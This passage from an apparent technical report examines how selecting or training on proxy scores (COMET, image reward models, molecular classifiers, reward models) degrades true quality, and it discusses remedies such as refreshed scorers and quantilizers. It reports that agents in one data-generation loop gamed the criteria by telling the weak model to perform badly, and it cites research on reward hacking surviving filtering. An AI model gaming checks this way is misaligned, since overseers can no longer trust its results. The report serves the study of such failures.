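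In their own experiments, Pombal and colleagues selected among 20 candidate Chinese translations of each English sentence. Selecting with COMET raised the COMET score from 87.2 to 88.4 but lowered chrF from 43.2 to 39.8. By a published rule of thumb, people would prefer a system with that COMET gain more than 90% of the time, but Pombal and colleagues think this is an overestimate here. They found a similar distortion when they compared COMET with human scores on a later test set. Language models used as judges had the same problem. When Prometheus 2, one such model, was used to select translations from Chinese, the average rating it gave rose from 3.54 to 4.06, while every specialised translation metric fell.

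Filtering training data with a metric did less damage. Pombal and colleagues trained small models on the top-scoring 80,000 of 10 million translated sentences, using a different metric for each model. Each model did best on the metric used to select its data, or on a closely related one, but on most metrics all of them beat a model trained on a random sample. A metric used to filter training data affects the output only through what the model learns, so the model is less likely to reproduce the metric's particular errors.

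### Choosing among generated images

In image generation, a model produces candidate pictures from a written prompt, and the proxy score estimates how well each picture matches the prompt. In *Confidence-Aware Reward Optimization for Fine-Tuning Text-to-Image Models*, Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2024) generated images with Stable Diffusion 2.1 and used each of five scorers to select the best of 16, 64 and 256. CLIP and BLIP-2 are general-purpose models that measure the similarity between an image and a text. ImageReward and PickScore are reward models trained on people's preferences between images. The fifth, TextNorm, is a correction that Kim and colleagues devised and applied to ImageReward and PickScore.

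Images selected with BLIP-2 got worse as N grew. The other scorers generally gave better results, but many of ImageReward's selections showed only part of an object, and some of CLIP's looked less realistic at higher N. These observations come from example images, so they don't establish how often such problems occur.

A larger test helps to explain why BLIP-2 did worst. Kim and colleagues collected 550 prompts with 50 images each and asked three people whether each image matched its prompt. The table shows how often each scorer ranked a matching image above a non-matching one for two kinds of prompt, one like "a cat and a dog" and the other like "three deer".

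| Scorer | Two objects | Number of objects |
|---|---|---|
| BLIP-2 | 61% | 57% |
| CLIP | 72% | 60% |
| ImageReward | 77% | 66% |
| PickScore | 79% | 73% |
| TextNorm | 84% | 81% |

An ordinary test of ranking accuracy reveals BLIP-2's weakness, as it did for the reward models that made code worse on MBPP+. All four uncorrected scorers were least accurate on prompts that specify a number of objects. COMET has a similar weakness with numbers, and the cause may be the same kind, since a picture of four deer looks much like a picture of three.

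TextNorm compares the score for the real prompt with scores for similar prompts that mean something else. For "two dogs", the alternatives might include "three dogs" and "three cats", which a language model can write. If r(x₀, y) is the original score of image y for the real prompt x₀, and x₁ to x_m are the alternatives, the corrected score is

exp(r(x₀, y)/τ) / [exp(r(x₀, y)/τ) + Σⱼ exp(r(xⱼ, y)/τ)],

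where τ is a constant that sets how sharply the correction responds to differences. Take τ = 1 and "three dogs" as the only alternative. An image that scores 2.0 for "two dogs" and 2.1 for "three dogs" gets a corrected score of 0.48. An image that scores only 1.5 for "two dogs" but 0.5 for "three dogs" gets 0.73 and now ranks higher. Unlike a simple recalibration, the correction can therefore change which image wins.

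Most of the improvement seems to come from combining two reward models. Across the whole benchmark, PickScore ranked 76.4% of pairs correctly. Correcting its scores raised this to 78.0%, and adding ImageReward raised it to 82.2%. Accuracy fell to 64.1% when the alternative prompts were random, so the choice of alternatives matters a lot. Kim and colleagues also tuned TextNorm's settings on the same benchmark, which probably inflates its accuracy a little.

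TextNorm also did well in human ratings of best-of-N images. When Kim and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train the image generator on TextNorm's scores, however, the images matched their prompts much better but their visual quality declined. They suspect this was because the benchmark's labellers had judged mainly whether an image matched its prompt. The correction made the score a better measure of matching, but the score hardly covered visual quality, which the stronger optimisation of reinforcement learning then reduced.

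### Control classifiers for molecules

Drug designers generate candidate molecules and score them with a classifier that predicts whether each one will act on a chosen protein. *Generative Deep Learning for de Novo Drug Design* (2025) lists reward hacking among the risks of this approach, along with a loss of chemical diversity. A laboratory test would measure true quality, but someone has to make the molecule first. In a 2019 experiment, Renz and colleagues instead checked the molecules with additional classifiers. *Explaining and avoiding failure modes in goal-directed generation of small molecules* (Langevin, Vuilleumier and Bianciotto, 2022) reproduces the experiment and describes its steps.

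1. Renz and colleagues took a set of molecules with known activity against one protein and divided it at random into two halves, with the same share of active molecules in each.
2. They trained a classifier on the first half. It was a random forest, a collection of decision trees, and its score was the share of trees that classified a molecule as active. This optimisation score guided the generator.
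3. They trained a second random forest on the same half, starting from a different random seed. Its score was the model control.
4. They trained a third random forest on the other half. Its score was the data control.

They did this for three proteins and ran three generation algorithms on each. A feature that makes a molecule active should raise all three scores. A quirk of one forest should raise only the optimisation score, and a coincidence in the first half of the data should raise the first two scores but not the data control.

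As the generators improved the optimisation score, both control scores levelled off at much lower values, and in some runs they declined. Renz and colleagues concluded that the generators were exploiting biases in the classifier and its training data. They recommended stopping when the control scores stop rising, although this leaves only half of the data to train the classifier that guides the generator.

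Langevin and colleagues found that the classifiers disagreed even before optimisation. They set aside 10% of the molecules, repeated the split on the rest, and compared the classifiers' scores on the held-out molecules and close chemical variants of them. Among the molecules with the highest optimisation scores, the data control score differed from the optimisation score by about 0.3 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1. For the protein EGFR, the top molecules had optimisation scores between 0.5 and 0.6 and data control scores below 0.2. A generator that only found more molecules like these would show the same gap.

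Langevin and colleagues then estimated the range of control scores to expect at each optimisation score. The control scores from the generators never fell below that range. In two further tasks, where the classifiers agreed well on the original data, they did not see the failure.

Their explanation fits regressional Goodhart. In the example with two metrics, a second metric with independent errors rises only half as much as the first, even though quality is improving. A gap between the optimisation score and a control score is therefore normal when the classifier is noisy. The classifiers here must have been very noisy, since the EGFR data contained only 40 active molecules, about 20 in each half.

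The reply does not rule out exploitation by the generators, as Langevin and colleagues acknowledge. Control scores can stay within the expected range even with some exploitation. Also, no EGFR molecule in the comparison set scored above 0.6, so the comparison gives no direct estimate of what to expect from generated molecules with higher scores.

The practical warning still holds, because a high optimisation score was a poor guide to the other classifiers' scores even before any molecules were generated. A team that selected on it would have been disappointed whether or not optimisation made the classifier less reliable. The experiment no longer supports the stronger conclusion that it did. Other studies show that generated molecules can be unlike real ones. Renz and colleagues found that many were unstable, impossible to synthesise or built from very unusual fragments. *Realistic molecule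 optimization on a learned graph manifold* (Brossard, Frigo and Dehaene, 2021) reports that several methods based on reinforcement learning usually produced unrealistic molecules, despite measures designed to prevent this.

The difference between the two controls is relevant to *Classifier-Guided Latent Diffusion for Small-Molecule Generation* (Forooghi, Rueda and Ngom, 2026), which generates molecules with a diffusion model. The model starts from random noise and refines it step by step. At each step, a small network called a guidance head pushes the result towards a desired property, such as the ability to cross from the blood into the brain. A separate classifier then scores the molecules, and those with a predicted probability above 0.5 count as successes.

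The network that guides generation is therefore not used to score its own results. But the classifier that scores them was trained on the same labelled molecules, represented numerically in the same way, and the pipeline also uses it for reranking. It resembles the model control in Renz and colleagues' experiment, not the data control. When Langevin and colleagues compared scores on molecules outside the training data, the gap between the optimisation score and the data control score grew as the optimisation score rose, but the gap to the model control score did not. A classifier trained on the same data is likely to miss errors that come from that data.

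| Property | Success without guidance | Success with the strongest guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Crosses into the brain | 89.2% | 94.7% |
| Inhibits the enzyme BACE-1 | 8.9% | 13.8% |

These figures show that guidance raises a related classifier's score. Forooghi and colleagues also measured whether the molecules were chemically valid, new and varied. These measures are independent of the classifier but do not test the desired property. The researchers warn that all the property results are predictions and call for independently validated predictors.

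### Docking scores

Some pipelines score molecules with a docking program, which fits each molecule into a model of the target protein and estimates how tightly it binds. *Directly Optimizing for Synthesizability in Generative Molecular Design using Retrosynthesis Models* (Guo and Schwaller, 2024) used a generator called Saturn to optimise only the docking score for one protein. After 10,000 evaluations, Saturn's best molecules had about the same docking scores as those other methods found with up to 400,000. But Saturn's molecules were heavy and greasy, with low scores for drug-likeness. Greasy molecules tend to bind to many proteins and dissolve poorly, so they make bad drugs even when their docking scores are good.

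Guo and Schwaller included this single run only to demonstrate the problem, but the published results of four other methods that optimised the same docking score look similar. Their top molecules had an average drug-likeness between 0.22 and 0.45, on a scale from 0 to 1.

Guo and Schwaller's remedy is to score every property that matters. They multiplied the separate scores and took a root, so a very low score on one property pulls down the total. The table compares two versions, each averaged over ten runs of 1,000 evaluations. The "synthesis route" component checks whether a planning program can find a way to make the molecule.

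| Properties in the score | Drug-likeness | Molecular weight | Distinct molecules with strong docking scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Docking, synthesis route | 0.36 | 442 | 49 |
| Docking, synthesis route, drug-likeness, structural simplicity | 0.70 | 368 | 4 |

The longer list gave lighter and more drug-like molecules, but far fewer of them. Once drug-likeness is part of the score, a high value is no longer independent evidence of a good molecule, for the same reason that COMET can't be used to judge translations selected with COMET. The remedy deals with greasiness because chemists already knew to look for it, but it doesn't protect against flaws that nobody has thought to score.

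*A Risk-Tiered Validation Framework for Artificial Intelligence in Drug Discovery* (2026) uses the term "surrogate misalignment" for cases where a score does not reflect the real biological goal, and lists it as a persistent failure in molecular generation.

### Why protein designs leave the training data

Protein designers search for amino acid sequences and score them with a predictor trained on laboratory measurements. David Brookes, Clara Fannjiang and Jennifer Listgarten have worked on methods for this kind of search, and a central concern of their work is that pursuing the design goal moves the search away from the predictor's training data. For example, a designer who wants a protein that glows more brightly than any known one is looking for a sequence unlike those already measured.

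The number of possible sequences makes this hard to avoid. A protein of 200 amino acids has 3,800 variants that differ from it in one position, which a large experiment could measure in full, but more than 10^29 that differ in ten. If the predictor has learned that each of ten changes makes the protein slightly brighter, it may give a very high score to the variant with all ten, even if the combination prevents the protein from folding. Predictions also tend to have larger errors far from the training data, so some of the highest scores will go to distant variants simply because the errors are large. A test on randomly chosen measured variants would not reveal these errors, because those variants all lie close to the training data.

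Measuring new designs and retraining the predictor widens the range of designs for which it is reliable, but each round requires laboratory work. Like a docking score, a predictor of a single property doesn't account for other properties. The risk-tiered framework lists clumping and unwanted immune reactions among the persistent problems of protein and antibody design, and a score for binding alone would miss both.

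### How the cost of a true test affects the evidence

Across these domains, selection improved what the score measured well and often damaged something that it measured badly or not at all. The damage was to numbers and names with COMET, to whole objects and realism with image scorers, and to solubility with docking. The pipelines differ in how hard they select. In the best-of-N experiments on translations and images, the pipeline made a single choice among at most 256 candidates. Molecular generators adjust to the score repeatedly over thousands of evaluations, so they have more opportunity to reach unfamiliar candidates.

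The more important difference is how hard it is to check whether selection has worked. Anyone can see whether a picture contains three deer, and Kim and colleagues collected 82,500 such judgements, but translation needs bilingual raters. Kovacs and colleagues could afford only one rater per translation, but they still collected ratings for nearly 30,000 translations, enough to show that several neural metrics were wrong about the same output.

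Designed molecules can't always be made. Guo and Schwaller cite a project that ordered 70 computer-designed compounds from a supplier, which made 58. Those compounds still needed testing, and one that succeeds in a laboratory test is still far from being a working drug. According to Brossard and colleagues, each new drug takes 10 to 15 years and costs one to three billion dollars, and about one candidate in ten thousand reaches the market.

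The molecular experiments described here did not involve making any molecules. They checked one computer score against another, a kind of check that failed in translation when people examined the results. The evidence of harm is therefore strongest for translation, where a true test is practical, and weaker for molecules, where a wrong choice has far worse consequences. We can infer little about how common failures are in molecular design from the lack of measured ones.

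## What happens when survivors shape the next round

Best-of-N does not change the generator, so the shop selects its thousandth reply under the same selection pressure as its first. Many other pipelines use the scores from one round to change the next round, as the molecular generators did over thousands of evaluations.

The shop could do this by training its generator on the replies that the classifier selected. It could also have a language model judge the replies and use the judge's comments to rewrite the generator's instructions. Or it could leave the generator unchanged and select again from a new batch, perhaps with the last round's selected replies added. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) compares these three routes.

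Training can make the model often write replies that the original model would hardly ever have written, and engineers can't easily tell from the new parameters what has changed. A rewritten prompt also affects every later reply, but engineers can read it, compare it with the old one and restore the old one if necessary. Its effects are harder to predict than its length suggests, because one added line may change the model's behaviour more than a whole page. Selecting again doesn't change what the generator can write, so errors can build up only outside it, for example in a pass mark that engineers keep adjusting.

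Wahi describes a production system in which one change to a prompt raised the share of explanations that a judge accepted from 23.1% to 80.0%. The new prompt used the judge's preferred vocabulary. The system's purpose was to identify defects, and its precision at that task stayed the same.

### Two faulty scores with opposite results

Wahi tests whether prompting is the safest way to change the generator's behaviour, which seems plausible because a prompt has less freedom than a full set of parameters. The test uses an example with only five possible outputs, so the results can be calculated exactly. Proxy A overrates two rare outputs, and proxy B overrates the most common one.

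| Output | Probability before optimisation | True quality | Proxy A | Proxy B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.500 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.90 |
| b | 0.300 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| c | 0.160 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| d | 0.035 | 0.40 | 0.92 | 0.40 |
| e | 0.005 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.10 |

To imitate training, Wahi multiplies each output's probability by exp(λ × proxy score) and rescales, with λ rising to 20. Selection is ordinary best-of-N, with N up to 4,096. The stand-in for a prompt has less freedom, because it can only shift probability along one fixed direction, from a towards e or back. It does this by multiplying the five probabilities by exp(−t), 1, exp(t), exp(1.5t) and exp(2t) and rescaling, with t limited to between −2 and 2. Average true quality is 0.31 before optimisation.

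| Route | Proxy A, at the best point | Proxy A, at the strongest setting | Proxy B, at the strongest setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 0.67 | 0.40 | 0.09 |
| Selection | 0.68 | 0.10 | 0.00 |
| Prompt | 0.61 | 0.60 | 0.04 |

With proxy A, the prompt does slightly worse than the other routes at their best and much better than they do at full strength. The limit on t stops it from reaching output e. If t could go up to 4, true quality would fall to 0.40 with the prompt too. With proxy B, the same limit hardly helps, because the overrated output already makes up half of everything the generator writes, and the prompt gives lower quality than training does.

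Real prompts do not shift probabilities along a single line, and Wahi does not claim that they do. But the example rules out a general ranking of the three routes by safety, because the result depends on whether a route can reach the outputs that the classifier scores wrongly. It also bears on the common precaution of limiting how much of a prompt each round may change. Many small edits can add up to a large one, and an edit's length is a poor guide to how far it moves the generator's outputs.

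### How selection compounds

Suppose the shop keeps the top-scoring 10% of its drafts and trains a new generator that reproduces the distribution of survivors exactly. It then keeps the top 10% of the new generator's drafts. If the classifier has not changed, this is equivalent to keeping the top 1% of the first generator's drafts. After k rounds, it is equivalent to keeping the top 10^−k, and the KL divergence of the survivors from the first generator's distribution is k·log 10, or 2.30 nats per round.

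When survivors shape the next round, very strong selection takes far fewer drafts. To get 1,000 drafts from the top 0.1% in a single round, the shop would have to generate a million. In three rounds, it needs only 10,000 per round.

In the 30/69/1 example, 90% of the survivors are good after the first round, so a team that checked then would be satisfied, but after the second round all the survivors are false promises.

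Best-of-N compounds in the same way. The winner of one round sits below position u in the original ranking with probability u^N. If the new generator reproduces the winners, the best of N new drafts sits below u with probability (u^N)^N. Two rounds are therefore equivalent to one round of best-of-N², and k rounds to best-of-N^k. Selection is much weaker if the generator doesn't change, because keeping the best draft from k batches is only equivalent to best-of-kN. The table gives the chance of sending a good reply in the 30/69/1 example when N is 10.

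| Rounds | Unchanged generator, best draft so far | Generator trained on the winners |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| 2 | 0.82 | 0.37 |
| 3 | 0.74 | below 0.001 |

A filter with a fixed threshold can stop selecting between drafts. If the threshold is 0.9 and the new generator reproduces only drafts that scored above it, they all pass in the next round. Selection starts again if engineers raise the threshold to bring the acceptance rate back down.

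Real training differs from this calculation in several ways. A model generalises from its training examples instead of copying them, so it may write drafts that the first generator would not have produced in a million attempts. The figure of 10^−k then no longer describes the generator's output. The number of survivors is also finite, so rare kinds of draft can disappear by chance. If one kind makes up one in a thousand survivors on average, a sample of 1,000 has a 37% chance of containing none, and the next generator may stop writing it.

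Random error in the score makes the total pressure weaker than 10^−k. If a judge scores the same draft differently each time, some survivors were merely lucky, and similar drafts will have no advantage in the next round. But errors that the judge makes every time accumulate, so repeated rounds tend to remove the lucky drafts and keep the ones that the judge consistently overrates.

### Refreshing the scorer between rounds

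The calculation also assumes that the scorer stays the same. Developers who use reward models often collect new human comparisons on the current generator's outputs and train a new reward model before they continue. Gao and colleagues worked out how much this should help with reinforcement learning, for which they had fitted a slightly different curve from the one for best-of-N:

R = d(a − b·log d), with d = √KL as before.

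Suppose that k rounds, each with a fresh reward model, cover the same total distance d. Each round covers d/k and contributes (d/k)(a − b·log(d/k)) to the gold score. Added together, they give

R = d(a − b·log d + b·log k),

so refreshing the scorer adds b·d·log k. The coefficient a is unaffected, which means that new reward models should do nothing about the part of the error that Gao and colleagues attribute to regressional Goodhart.

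The derivation assumes that a and b are the same in every round and that the distances d add up across rounds. With invented values of a = 1, b = 0.4 and d = 12, it predicts the following gold scores.

| Rounds | Predicted gold score |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.07 |
| 2 | 3.40 |
| 4 | 6.73 |
| 8 | 10.05 |

The formula adds the same amount for every doubling of the number of rounds, without limit, which can't be right. Gao and colleagues say that it must fail beyond some number of rounds, because their curve does not hold over very short distances. The second assumption suits reinforcement learning, where the KL divergence grows roughly with the square of the number of training steps. It does not suit the filter above, where the nats themselves add up, so the formula does not apply directly to training on survivors.

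Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi ran this kind of loop for four rounds in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025). They used a 7-billion-parameter gold model in place of the human labellers in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In each round, the latest 410-million-parameter generator wrote two replies to each of 1,000 instructions, and the gold model picked the better reply in each pair. They then trained a new 70-million-parameter reward model on these choices and used its scores to train the generator with reinforcement learning for 6,000 steps.

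Refreshing the reward model helped. In the first round, the gold score fell below zero once the generator had moved more than about 200 nats. When the generator restarted from the original model each time, the gold score in the fourth round stayed positive even at that distance. The gap between proxy and gold scores narrowed from round to round, but most methods gained little after the third round, and all still showed some over-optimisation. Wolf and colleagues also compared the full distributions of the two scores, because averages can miss errors among the highest-scoring replies. In every round, the distributions drifted apart again at high KL divergence.

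They compared several ways to pass information from one round to the next.

| Choice | Options | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Data for the new reward model | Latest round only, a fixed-size sample from all rounds, or everything | Everything worked best |
| Scorer | Latest reward model, average score of all models so far, lowest score of all, or one model with averaged parameters | Similar results with small reward models |
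| Starting point for the generator | Original model, previous round's model, or a blend | The original model was the most reliable |

When all the data is kept, the last reward model is trained on four times as many comparisons as the first, so the benefit may come partly from quantity. Quantity cannot be the whole explanation, because reward models trained on only the latest 1,000 comparisons also prevented the collapse seen in the first round. Combining scorers helped more with larger reward models. At 160 million parameters, using the scorers' average or lowest score worked almost as well as keeping all the data.

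The model that each round started from made the biggest difference. When each round continued from the previous round's generator, the model over-optimised again in the second round, and its average gold score did not rise above zero in the third or fourth. When each round restarted from the original model, with data sampled the same way, results improved each time. Blending the two models gave steady progress on average, but runs that had over-optimised badly did not recover.

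The formula describes a generator that continues from where the last round stopped, but that arrangement did worst. The experiment is not quite a fair test of the formula, because each round trained for the full 6,000 steps instead of covering a fraction of a fixed distance, so the generator had already passed its peak before the first new reward model arrived. The results agree with the formula's qualitative predictions that refreshing helps and that each extra round adds less. Its assumption of constant coefficients probably does not hold, since the reward models became more robust from round to round. The results suggest that a developer who wants to continue from the latest model has to refresh the scorer before quality starts to fall.

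All of these results come from small models and rest on a gold model's scores instead of human judgement.

### Restarting from the base model

Restarting also helped in a loop with a much more reliable filter. *Beyond Human Data* (Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues, 2023) introduced a method called ReST-EM and applied it to PaLM 2, a family of Google language models. The model wrote many solutions to each of 7,500 competition maths problems and 2,342 programming problems. An automatic check kept the correct ones, and the researchers fine-tuned the model on these before generating the next batch.

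Each round fine-tuned the original base model, whereas an earlier version of the method fine-tuned the model from the previous round. The two approaches did about equally well on the kind of task used in training, but restarting from the base model gave much better results on other tasks.

Earlier selection still has an effect after a restart, because the second round's training solutions come from the model that the first round produced and so reflect what passed the filter. The restart does remove the accumulated drift in the model's parameters, including changes unrelated to solving the problems.

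Singh and colleagues found that models trained on their own filtered solutions did better than models trained on human-written ones, but the gains shrank after a couple of rounds. They suspect overfitting to the small set of training problems. This differs from over-optimisation of a faulty score, although a check of the final answer can also accept faulty solutions. In preliminary experiments, showing the model the correct answer and asking it to write a solution produced many more solutions that reached the right answer by faulty reasoning.

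### Loss of variety

Repeated selection can also do damage when the score is exactly right. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues, 2024) studies a loop that already exists on the web, in which an image generator offers a user several pictures, the user picks one, and the chosen pictures end up in the training data for later models.

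In their model, the user sees K candidates and picks candidate x with a probability proportional to exp(r(x)), where r is the reward, a measure of how much people like it. A single round can make a picture at most K times as likely as before. When K is very large, each round multiplies the probability of every picture by exp(r(x)) and rescales, so after t rounds the distribution is

p_t(x) ∝ p₀(x)·exp(t·r(x)).

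Picking favourites for t rounds gives the same solution as reinforcement learning from human feedback that maximises the average reward minus β times the KL divergence from the original model, with β = 1/t. This holds even if nobody computes a reward or intends to optimise anything. Ten rounds are therefore equivalent to training with a tenth of the KL penalty that corresponds to one round.

A slight preference is enough to remove most of the variety. Suppose landscapes and portraits start equally common, and landscapes have a reward 0.1 higher. Landscapes make up 73% of pictures after ten rounds and 99.3% after fifty.

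Ferbach and colleagues prove that, for any K above one, the average of exp(r) rises in each round by at least an amount proportional to its variance. Selection removes the differences in reward that drive this improvement, so in the limit the variance is zero and only pictures with the maximum reward remain. If many different pictures share that maximum, the model keeps the variety among them but stops producing any others.

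The shop's replies would eventually all sound like the single most popular one. Customers with ordinary questions might never notice, but those with unusual questions would get worse replies, because the generator would no longer write the drafts that could have helped them. Changing the classifier later wouldn't bring those drafts back, because a classifier can only select from what the generator writes.

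Mixing real data into each round changes the outcome. Suppose the training set contains five real pictures for every selected one. If a kind of picture makes up 12% of the real data, it makes up at least 10% of the mixture, however unpopular it is and however many rounds have passed. Ferbach and colleagues also prove a limit on the overall drift. With λ selected pictures for each real one, the KL divergence from the real data never exceeds

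−log(1 − λ(K − 1)),

as long as selected pictures make up less than 1/K of the mixture. With five real pictures for each selected one and a choice among four candidates, the limit is 0.92 nats. The average reward still ends up higher than it was in the real data.

The researchers tried both versions on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes such as aeroplanes and dogs. In each round, the model generated 50,000 images, a simulated user picked 2,500 of them, and the researchers retrained the model. When the reward was an image classifier's probability that the picture showed an aeroplane, the model was generating almost only aeroplanes within ten rounds.

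These proofs assume that people's tastes never change, but *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (Wei, Xie and colleagues, 2026) models users who come to like what they often see. Without outside reference data, whichever output has an initial advantage eventually takes over, so the result depends on where the loop started. With enough reference data, the loop settles into the same state wherever it started.

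The proportion of real data matters even more if some of the people who pick the outputs are hostile. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025) reports CIFAR-10 experiments in which an attacker manipulated the choices. Real data brought the generated images closer to the real distribution, but a limited amount was not enough to defend against the attack.

### Loops that use a judge's comments

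Some recent pipelines have a judge explain why a rejected candidate failed, then use the explanation to produce a better one.

In *Autodata*, Kulikov, Whitehouse and colleagues (2026) built such a loop at Meta to write training questions. One model writes a question about a computer science paper and a marking scheme for it. A weak model with 4 billion parameters and a strong one with 397 billion try to answer the question, and a judge marks their answers. The loop accepts the question only if the strong model averages at least 65%, the weak model scores below 50%, and the gap is at least 20 percentage points. Otherwise, the coordinating agent tells the question writer what went wrong and asks for another question.

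An accepted question took 6.6 rounds on average. The gap between the two models was 2 points for questions written in the ordinary way and 31 points for accepted ones. The loop selects for a large gap, so the gap alone does not show that the accepted questions are better. To test this, Kulikov and colleagues trained the weak model on each set of questions and compared the results on three kinds of task.

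- On computer science, training on the loop's questions gave higher scores on held-out questions from both sources. But Kimi-K2.6, the model that judged questions inside the loop, also supplied the training reward and marked the final test.
- On law, they used PRBench, an existing benchmark, and had GPT-5 mark the answers again. The trained model scored 0.441, compared with 0.377 after training on ordinary generated questions and 0.280 before training. Kimi-K2.6 gave lower scores but the same ranking.
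- On scientific reasoning, accuracy on an outside benchmark rose from 50.4% to 51.5%, compared with 51.1% for training on ordinary generated questions.

The legal result is the strongest evidence, since the second marker had no part in the loop. The result is not fully independent, though, because the judge in the legal loop used the models' PRBench performance in deciding which questions to accept. The scientific gain is small. On the loop's own held-out science questions, about half of the newly correct answers came from the trained model finishing within its token limit where the untrained model had run out of tokens.

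Kulikov and colleagues also report that agents in the loop cheated. Some instructed the weak model to be weak, which widens the gap between the two models without improving the question. The researchers responded by further restricting what the agents could do. Some accepted questions also depended on particular experimental figures from a paper instead of reasoning that would apply elsewhere, so they may teach very little even though they separate the two models well.

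A second, outer loop rewrote the agents' prompts, which raised the share of questions that met the criteria from 62.1% to 79.6%. One rule that emerged was that marking schemes should award points but never deduct them, because deductions lowered the strong model's scores without separating the models any better. This may be a real improvement, or it may make the criteria easier to meet while errors go unpenalised. The pass rate can't show which, because the same criteria guided the rewriting.

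*Provenance-Grounded Gating and Adaptive Recovery in Synthetic Post-Training Data Curation* (Bhattacharjee, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes a pipeline that records the source passage behind every generated question and answer. One filter checks the answer's claims against that passage, and another scores the answer's general quality without seeing the passage. When the first filter rejects an answer, a diagnostic step identifies the kind of failure, changes the generator's settings and tries again, up to four times. When the second filter rejects an answer, a model rewrites it once.

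The researchers checked the filters in two ways that did not depend on the filters' own scores. They first used 3,507 replies from FaithDial, a dataset labelled for faithfulness to a source. With the largest judge, the passage-based filter had an F1 score, which combines precision and recall on a scale from 0 to 1, of 0.61. The quality filter scored only 0.18 because it rejected most of the faithful replies. The researchers also planted faults in about a fifth of their own samples. With the largest generator, the pipeline that diagnosed failures caught 89% of these faults, while one that only retried caught 49%.

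The benefit to the trained model was much less clear. Bhattacharjee and colleagues fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter model on each version of the data and tested it on 1,400 held-out instructions. They scored its answers against reference answers using ROUGE-L, which measures overlapping wording.

| Generator | No filter | Both filters | Filters and repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion parameters | 0.523 | 0.539 | 0.538 |
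| 4 billion parameters | 0.558 | 0.561 | 0.560 |
| 8 billion parameters | 0.573 | 0.576 | 0.559 |

Filtering helped the smallest generator a little. With the largest, repair let more answers through the filters, but the model trained on them did slightly worse than one trained on unfiltered data. Bhattacharjee and colleagues caution that many of these differences could be noise. Repair could still plausibly do some harm, because each attempt gives a bad answer another chance to pass. If a filter wrongly accepts 5% of bad answers, an answer that is still bad after each of four repairs has a 23% chance of getting through.

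### Traits that the filter does not see

In the loops described so far, the damage mostly involved something the score measured badly. A loop can also change features the score was never meant to measure.

Ferbach and colleagues ran their CIFAR-10 loop again with a different reward, the image classifier's confidence in its best guess. This reward favours clear pictures and does not target any particular class. The ten classes began in roughly equal numbers but grew increasingly unbalanced, because the classifier was more confident about some kinds of object than others. When the researchers mixed in two real images for every selected one, the classes stayed approximately equal and the reward still rose before levelling off.

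The first round of such a drift is easy to miss. Suppose 20% of the shop's drafts contain a mild apology, and 25% of the survivors do. If every round multiplies the odds of an apology by the same factor as this one, apologies appear in 51% of drafts after five rounds and 82% after ten.

An engineer who knows about a trait can count how often it appears and correct the balance, but that may not work if the trait leaves no visible sign in the survivors. Azarbal and colleagues (2025) found that training on answers filtered to remove every instance of reward hacking still increased reward hacking in the trained model. Cloud and colleagues (2025) describe a related effect, subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from another model's outputs even though those outputs seem unrelated to the trait. A stricter filter would not help in such cases, because each survivor is acceptable on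 its own and the trait appears only in the behaviour of the generator trained on the survivors.

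## Selection rules that limit over-optimisation

A team that cannot change its generator or classifier can still change how it chooses among the scored candidates. In the 30/69/1 example, best-of-N fails because it always sends the top-scoring draft, which is increasingly likely to be a false promise as N grows. Several other rules give some protection against this, but the drafts they select have lower scores.

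### Random choice among the survivors

One such rule uses a threshold filter to keep the top-scoring share q of drafts, then picks one of them at random. Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), described this rule in a 2016 paper and called it a quantilizer. She proposed it for powerful AI systems that choose among actions a human might take, but it works the same way for drafts.

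Choosing at random from the top-scoring fraction q of drafts makes each draft in that fraction 1/q times as likely as before and excludes the rest. No outcome can therefore become more than 1/q times as likely, however inaccurate the classifier is.

The same limit applies to average costs, as long as no outcome has a negative cost. According to MIRI's *New paper* (2015), an announcement of Taylor's work, a random choice from the top 10% costs at most 10 times as much on average as no selection, and one from the top 1% at most 100 times as much. If a false promise costs the shop £50 and 1% of drafts contain one, false promises cost an average of 50p per unfiltered reply and at most £5 per reply chosen at random from the top 10%.

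A pipeline that draws N drafts and picks one at random from the K highest-scoring has a similar guarantee. Each draft has at most a 1/K chance of selection, so no outcome becomes more than N/K times as likely. Best-of-N is the case where K is 1, so its limit is N. For the same limit, the threshold filter gets higher scores on average. A random draft from the top 1% is at the 99.5th percentile on average, while the winner of best-of-100 is at the 99.0th.

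The table applies the filter to the 30/69/1 example.

| Share kept | Good drafts among survivors | False promises among survivors |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 30% | 1% |
| 50% | 60% | 2% |
| 31% | 97% | 3% |
| 10% | 90% | 10% |
| 2% | 50% | 50% |
| 1% | 0% | 100% |

The filter never removes a false promise, so the false promises reach the limit of 1/q in every row. Even so, the filter does much better than best-of-N if the shop keeps enough drafts. With the same 100 drafts, choosing at random from the top 20 gives a good reply about 95% of the time, compared with 37% for best-of-100.

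The looser filter works better because the good drafts are all equally good. At 31%, the filter has already removed the ordinary bad drafts. Tightening it further discards only good ones, so drafts with false promises become a larger share of what is left.

A stricter filter can be better if some good drafts are worth more than others. Suppose the highest-ranked sixth of the good drafts (5% of all drafts) are worth 3 points each, the other good drafts 1 point and all bad drafts nothing. The survivors then average 1.29 points if the shop keeps 31%, 1.90 at 10%, 2.50 at 6% and 1.50 at 2%, so 6% is best. But if a false promise counts as −10, the average is 0.97 at 31% and only 0.83 at 6%, so the looser filter is better again. The result also depends on where the classifier ranks the false promises. If it ranked them just above the ordinary bad drafts, keeping the top 30% would remove them all.

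The strength of the guarantee depends on the generator's error rate. If 1% of drafts contain a false promise and the shop keeps the top 1%, the guarantee allows every draft it keeps to contain one. The rule also doesn't make a useless score useful. Gui and colleagues in effect tested it with a limit of 8 when they compared the top four answers out of 32 with the average, and in six of 65 cases it still did worse than no selection.

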